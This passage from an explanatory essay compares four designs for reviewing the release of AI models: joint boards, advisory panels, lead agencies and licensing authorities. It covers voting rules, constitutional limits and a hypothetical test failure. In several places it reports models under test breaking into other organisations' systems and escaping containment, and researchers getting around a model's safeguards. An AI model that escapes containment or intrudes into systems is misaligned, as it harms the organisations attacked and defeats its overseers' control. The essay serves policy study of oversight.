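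The two episodes also suggest how a joint release board might split. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic's restrictions could stop the military from using Claude, while Commerce acted after researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. On a joint board, the Pentagon's delegate might have asked for looser limits and Commerce's for tighter ones. Delegates with full mandates could have stated these positions sooner, but the board would still have needed a rule for choosing between them.

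Hegseth had clear authority and acted within days of the public break, so this was not a case of deferral. But he skipped steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion. The appeals court's majority called that a harmless error, Mondaq reports. A joint board required to hear the supplier first might have been slower, but it might also have produced a better record or a narrower ban.

### The comparison with drugs

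Drug approval is a closer match for release review. A private company develops the drug, pays for the trials and holds most of the evidence, and a regulator, which doesn't have to be a customer, decides whether the company may sell it.

In an interview with The Guardian, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for governments to regulate AI models through a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before releasing a model, companies would have to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that it does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. The Lebanese news site Libnanews dates the interview to 3 November 2026. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) had already reported Hinton's support for FDA-style approval on 8 October.

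Tom's Guide describes the proposed authority as a US federal agency, while Libnanews describes it as an international body. A single agency could let its own officials make the final decision. An international authority might well be a joint intergovernmental board, whose members would need mandates from their governments.

Hinton compares the present approach to AI with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He thinks that releasing a product and suing the company afterwards is the wrong order. The drug's history in the United States supports his view, and also shows that delay is not always a failure. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more evidence in 1960 and 1961. At the time, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within a fixed period, and her requests kept that rule from taking effect. To an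 impatient applicant, they would have looked much like deferral. In 1962 Congress changed the rule to require the agency's approval for new drugs.

The statistical evidence would be harder to produce for a general-purpose model. If a developer runs *n* independent tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand clean tests therefore support a rate below one in 1,000, but a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for requests that the testers missed.

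A drug trial also examines a fixed substance for a stated condition. Libnanews points out that people use a general model for very different tasks and can give it new tools after release, so the evidence would have to specify which uses and conditions the tests covered. For example, approval of a model that only writes text should not extend automatically to a version that can operate a company's computers. The authority might then have to approve combinations of model, tools and users, and could face far more decisions per product than a drug regulator does.

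Weighing benefit against harm is also difficult. A patient who takes a drug usually receives most of its benefit and bears most of its risk, whereas an AI model may help a programmer while a hospital suffers an attack that the model made easier. Tests of the model alone cannot settle how much risk to one person is acceptable for another's benefit. Somebody with recognised authority has to make that judgment, ideally before a particular company's launch depends on it.

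### Advice and decisions at the FDA

The FDA often consults advisory committees of outside experts about difficult applications. A committee discusses the evidence and may vote on questions from the agency, but the agency makes the decision. It usually follows the committee's advice, though it sometimes approves a drug the committee opposed or rejects one the committee supported.

Frequent agreement between an agency and its advisory committees would not prove that the committees have much influence. Suppose the agency's staff form a view on 100 applications before the committee meets. The committee agrees with them on 80, and the agency changes its mind on five of the other 20. The final decisions match the committee's advice 85% of the time, but the committee changed only a quarter of the decisions it could have changed. A release authority that used advisers should therefore record its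 provisional view before hearing them, so that outsiders could later count the changes.

These committees are evidence that not every board needs authority of its own. Their members serve as experts and do not have to speak for a ministry or a company, so they can answer without consulting anyone. If they disagree, the agency can still decide.

The NPOESS committee also left the final decision to one official. But its member agencies controlled money, staff and requirements that the programme needed, so a dispute between them could stop the work whatever the official decided. The FDA's outside advisers control nothing that the agency needs to reach its decision.

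## Ways to constitute a board

The FDA combines a licensing authority with panels of outside advisers. People have proposed each of these on its own for AI releases, as well as two other designs: a joint board whose votes bind the developer, and a lead agency that decides after consulting the rest of the government.

### Four designs and the case for each

Supporters of a joint board with delegated power can argue that no agency or developer knows enough to judge a release alone. A cyber agency understands attacks, a health department understands pathogens, and the developer understands the model. If each reviewer keeps a separate power to object, a developer can satisfy one and still face objections from another, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A board that holds all the reviewers' authority can make one decision that binds them all. Developers could base their plans on that decision, and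 each would know that its competitors faced the same rule.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains how companies could create such a board by contract, as a separate legal entity whose decisions they agree in advance to follow. The board could serve several companies and gain experience from all of them. But a company that ignored the board would, at worst, be legally liable for breach of contract, and a developer expecting billions from a launch might choose to pay. The paper predicts that few companies would give away so much power.

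Smaller developers may also distrust a board run by the largest ones. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, objected in September 2026 to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He was responding to Anthropic's request for looser antitrust rules on safety work.

The case for an advisory panel is that the people who know the model best should decide and answer for the result, while advisers can still notice what they missed. Schuett and colleagues describe ethics boards as an additional layer of defence and cite an internal DeepMind committee that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. California's law rests on similar reasoning about expertise, and Singer and colleagues add that the evidence the law produces can inform later rules.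 New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

A panel like this works only if the company consults it. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without asking its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which was the only way they could make the decision embarrassing. Axon paused the project within days, amid wide criticism.

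Putting one agency in the lead makes decisions faster and makes it clear who is accountable. Other departments advise, but none of them can hold up the decision. Anthropic has proposed a narrow version of this in a draft bill that it shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

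The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would spare developers conflicting orders. It would also have made the Fable 5 directive much harder to issue. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in the bill, though that doesn't make the idea wrong. A judge would probably have asked for the evidence that Anthropic says it never received in writing.

Supporters of a statutory licensing authority, such as Hinton, want the developer to show that its model is safe before anyone else bears the risk. If the authority does not act, the model is not released, so the public is not exposed to any danger from it. Unlike informal requests from the White House, a statute can also give all applicants the same published criteria and a right of appeal.

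A power to block is weaker than a licence, because the government must act before the launch to stop it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on such a power in September 2026, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a provision overriding state AI laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

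### The scientists' letter and the stability board

On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the 406 signatories. The letter followed several incidents in which models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems.

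The signatories want developers to keep such models off the internet at first and test them in strongly isolated environments. The new body would set standards for containment and for connecting models to outside networks. Developers would have to report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the body would eventually publish the reports. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared this reporting with the way airlines learn from one another's accidents. He thought countries could share reports without adopting identical regulations.

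The reported proposals for the international body do not include approving releases, although *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (BetaKit, 2026) calls it a regulator. The letter also gives the body no legal power over developers, so governments would have to make the reporting compulsory. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier, broader proposal by scientists for an international body that would make states adopt model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", meaning danger signs that trigger action.

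The letter mainly addresses the period before release, since a model can attack somebody while its developer is still testing it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view. A release board could prevent these incidents only if it also had authority over testing and internal use. But it could still learn from the reports, for example by checking whether models that escaped during tests had shown the same warning signs.

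Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call for international oversight. He considers the incidents mainly engineering failures, not evidence of an existential risk (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). The signatories partly agree with him about the cause, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). Containment standards would be useful on either view.

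Canada has been promoting a separate "technology stability board", which comes closer to release review. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release. But it is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. If it copied that institution, it would be an advisory board of governments. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December Solomon called the matter urgent but would not confirm that the board would exist.

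Twenty countries, including Canada and Germany, said in September that UN members should explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on the same day President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. An international board without the United States would struggle to get early access to most leading models. CNA reported that until 11 October the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving even Britain's AI Security Institute early access for testing.

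### What the charter has to settle

A charter should first list the decisions the board can make, step by step. The table gives one possible arrangement, with stricter defaults for irreversible releases.

| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to a hosted model | The board's staff | 5 working days | The developer may proceed |
| Access for selected partners | The board | 30 days | The developer may admit half the partners it proposed |
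| General access to a hosted model | The board | 30 days | A named minister has 5 more days; after that the developer may proceed |
| Publication of the weights | The board, after members consult their ministers | 90 days | The weights stay private |

The charter also has to say who sits on the board and what each member can agree to. A job title is not enough, as the NPOESS committee discovered. Each member could bring a public letter from the principal, with terms such as these:

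- The member may approve or refuse any hosted release without asking the ministry.
- She may accept new conditions at the meeting, as long as the board can later withdraw them.
- She must consult the minister before voting to publish weights. If the minister has not answered after two working days, she votes on her own judgment.
- The minister may replace her between cases, but may not reverse a vote she has cast.

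The last term, on removing members, is a compromise. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board to remove members only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of their decisions. That protects independent experts, but a government is unlikely to let a delegate it no longer trusts keep casting its vote.

Members also need alternates with the same written authority. Anyone who attends without it should count as an observer, so that the minutes show which seats were empty. Meta's Oversight Board doesn't allow members to vote by proxy, which makes sense for people chosen for their own judgment. But on a board whose members represent departments, a well-briefed deputy can fill the seat.

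Recusal rules should cover customers and competitors. A department that relies on a developer's model, or is in a lawsuit with the developer, has a conflict even if its delegate has no personal conflict. The charter should require an alternate from another office in such cases, because an empty seat can change the result. If a ten-member board needs a majority of all its members, six must agree even when only seven attend, whereas a majority of those present would be four. Under the first rule, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Schuett and colleagues warn that setting the quorum or majority too high can bias a board towards inaction.

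The board needs its own technical staff and the right to run tests, read internal results and interview employees. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can delay information or hide the important parts in long documents. Voluntary access may also come with restrictions. Weeks after agreeing to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying in October 2026 to limit what the evaluators could do with the information they gathered, according to a Reuters report summarised in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026). If companies fund the staff, they should pay several years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, so that they can't cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

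The board has to be able to meet at short notice. Meta's board gives its members at least eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person and normally two days' notice of a remote one, so only a remote meeting could be called in time for a 30-day review. For emergencies, the charter could let any member suspend a release for 72 hours, after which the suspension would end unless the board confirmed it. The member would have to send the developer the evidence in writing within a day. This would allow action as fast as the Fable 5 directive, but with an early check on whether the evidence was sound.

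Appeals should go to people who took no part in the decision, and they should be quick, because a court ruling after a year is little help to a company whose model is obsolete by then. If the board refuses to let a developer publish a model's weights, the refusal should stand during the appeal, but for a hosted model the appeal body could allow limited access. The board should publish its reasons, the votes and the dates, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Publication matters most for an advisory board, whose members have few other ways to press a developer to listen.

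### Counting the votes

The choice of voting rule determines which mistakes a board will make. Suppose that five members judge each model independently. Each one spots an unsafe model 80% of the time and clears a safe model 90% of the time. If *q* is the probability that a member votes for release, the probability that at least *m* of the five do so is

Σ C(5, *j*) *q*^*j* (1 − *q*)^(5 − *j*), summed from *j* = *m* to 5

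where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of five. For an unsafe model *q* is 0.2, and for a safe one it is 0.9.

| Votes needed for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer deciding alone | 20% | 10% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

A board of five that decides by majority releases far fewer unsafe models and holds far fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring more than a majority prevents more unsafe releases but also holds more safe models. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe. Requiring four votes instead of three then prevents about 5 unsafe releases per 1,000 models and holds another 66 safe ones, which is worthwhile if an unsafe release is more than 13 times as bad as holding a safe model. Requiring five votes instead of four prevents less than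 one further unsafe release and holds another 295 safe models, so an unsafe release would have to be more than 460 times as bad.

These results depend heavily on the members' judgments being independent. On a real board, all five members may read the same file from the developer. Suppose that in one unsafe case out of ten the file omits the fault, so nobody can spot it, and that each member spots the fault in 89% of the other unsafe cases. Each member still catches 80% of unsafe models overall. But a majority now releases 11% of them, and a unanimous board releases 10% instead of 0.03%. The unanimous board also still holds 41% of safe models. Independent tests would help this board far more than a stricter voting rule.

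Members may also change how they vote in response to the voting rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, so a juror who considers this may infer that the others have good evidence of guilt and vote with them despite personal doubts. In their model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and many other rules, including simple majority, do better.

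The same reasoning applies to a release board that must be unanimous. A member who has seen a warning sign knows that her vote matters only if the other four vote to release the model. If they all vote according to their own findings, and one model in ten is unsafe, the odds are then about 460 to 1 that the model is safe. If she considers an unsafe release 50 times as bad as holding back a safe model, she should vote for release.

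But if everyone ignored their own doubts, the votes would contain no information. In the equilibrium of this example, doubtful members vote for release about one time in five. The board then releases 0.6% of unsafe models, almost as many as under the four-vote rule, and holds back 34% of safe ones, about four times as many as under that rule. Frank discussion before the vote can remove much of this problem if the members have similar aims, because a doubtful member no longer has to guess what the others found. On a board of rival agencies or companies, some members may have reasons to withhold their findings.

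The calculation also helps to assess the emergency power. If any one member can suspend a release, at least one will do so for nearly every unsafe model, but also for 41% of safe ones. Unanimity would produce the same false alarms, but here each would delay the release by three days instead of blocking it. A majority could then decide using the results of a second round of tests.

### What public law allows

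The US Constitution limits who can appoint members of a federal board with binding power. Under its Appointments Clause, people who hold continuing federal positions and exercise significant authority under federal law are officers of the United States. The president must appoint them with the Senate's consent, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers. A company or foreign government therefore couldn't choose its own delegate for a seat with binding power on a US statutory board.

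Serving officials are easier to put on a board. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court accepted that military officers could become military judges without a second appointment. But a superior usually has to be able to overrule the board. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Court objected that no superior could review patent judges' final decisions, and gave the director of the patent office the power to do so. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) it upheld a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine what health insurers must cover, because the Health Secretary can dismiss the members and block their recommendations. Unless the Senate confirms a release board's members, a Senate-confirmed official would probably need to be able to review the board's decisions. The Constitution may therefore require a power similar to the Pentagon's power to overrule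 its delegate on NPOESS, even though that power caused delay.

Private bodies can advise an agency but can't take over its decisions. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private non-profit company to estimate how much telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld this by six votes to three, partly because the commission keeps the final say. The figures take effect if the commission doesn't act within 14 days. A private board might similarly prepare release decisions for an agency to accept or change. A statute that let the board bind rival developers directly would be much harder to defend in court. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck down a law under which large coal producers and miners could set hours and wages for the rest of the industry.

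The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when the US government sets up an advisory panel that includes outsiders. The panel needs a charter and a balanced membership. It normally has to announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead and hold them in public, though it can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. The panel may only advise, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. The act doesn't cover a committee of only full-time federal officials or a panel that a company creates to advise itself.

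The EU limits delegation through the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 Court of Justice ruling. The authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market had let private bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The court held that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. In 2014 the court allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law set detailed conditions and courts could review the ban. In 2024 it ruled that the plan for selling Banco Popular had gained legal force only through the Commission's approval.

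An EU release board could therefore probably apply a published test threshold, but it couldn't easily decide for itself how much danger is acceptable. That would be the main question for a model with unfamiliar abilities. The AI Act avoids this problem by giving enforcement to the Commission.

### A dangerous result on day 9

The designs differ most when a serious problem emerges during a review. Suppose a developer submits a hosted model for a 30-day review and plans to give 200 partners access on day 31. On day 9, government testers run the model against a copy of a hospital's network. In 3 of 20 attempts, it takes over the patient records system through a flaw nobody knew about. The developer expects to finish a filter by day 19 and needs five more days to test it.

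A joint board meets by video on day 11. If its five members have written authority, they can immediately make the launch conditional on the filter stopping at least 95 of 100 new attacks by day 24, then vote on day 25. If they have to consult their principals, and the assumptions of the earlier calculation hold, there is only a 17% chance that all five will have answers by day 25. The next fortnightly meeting is on day 39, but under the default rule in the table, the developer could admit 100 partners on day 31 with the fault unresolved. A better charter would suspend that default once testers report a serious fault.

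The developer's own advisory panel could meet on day 10. A government panel with outside members would normally wait until about day 25 because of the notice period. In either case, the developer decides whether to launch. A careful company would postpone the launch without being told to, and might find a better fix than the panel would have suggested. A company afraid of losing its partners to a competitor could launch on schedule with a half-tested filter, and the panel could only object or resign.

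A lead agency with its own power to impose conditions could consult the health department and the cyber agency for a few days and decide by day 14, even if one of them wanted a longer wait. Under Anthropic's bill, an outside evaluator who considered the risk imminent would have 72 hours to report it, so the Commerce Department would know by day 12. The department would then have to convince a judge that more than 50 people might die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage might exceed $1 billion. Three successes against a copy of one hospital's network might not be enough. If the judge refused, or the department never applied, the launch could go ahead.

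A licensing authority has no need to hurry, because the developer can't launch without its approval. Its staff might stop the clock on day 9, ask for the filter and a new set of tests, and license 50 partners on day 45. This is the safest outcome if the filter turns out to be weak. But if the filter was working on day 24, the last three weeks achieved nothing, and hospitals that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their software had to wait.

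### Where the supporters disagree

Supporters of all four designs could accept most of the charter: independent tests, written mandates, fixed dates and published reasons. They disagree about what should happen if the evidence is still unclear on day 31. Under a licensing system, the burden of doubt falls on the developer, because the launch cannot go ahead. Anthropic's bill puts that burden on the government and the public, because a judge must find a serious risk before anyone can stop the launch. A joint board can adopt either rule, so people who want a joint board may still disagree about which rule it should follow.

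Part of this disagreement is about facts. The voting example assumed that one model in ten is unsafe, and requiring a fourth vote made sense if an unsafe release was 13 times as bad as holding a safe model. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, that figure rises to about 1,400. Two people who care equally about safety can therefore want different voting rules because each expects a different share of models to be unsafe.

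They also disagree about whether a developer's knowledge of its model outweighs its interest in launching. Better records could narrow this dispute. If outside testers regularly found serious faults that developers had missed or played down, the case for leaving the decision with developers would be much weaker, but if they rarely did, compulsory review would be harder to justify. The incident register the scientists proposed would supply some of this evidence, but it would need to include faults found before release as well as those that caused harm.
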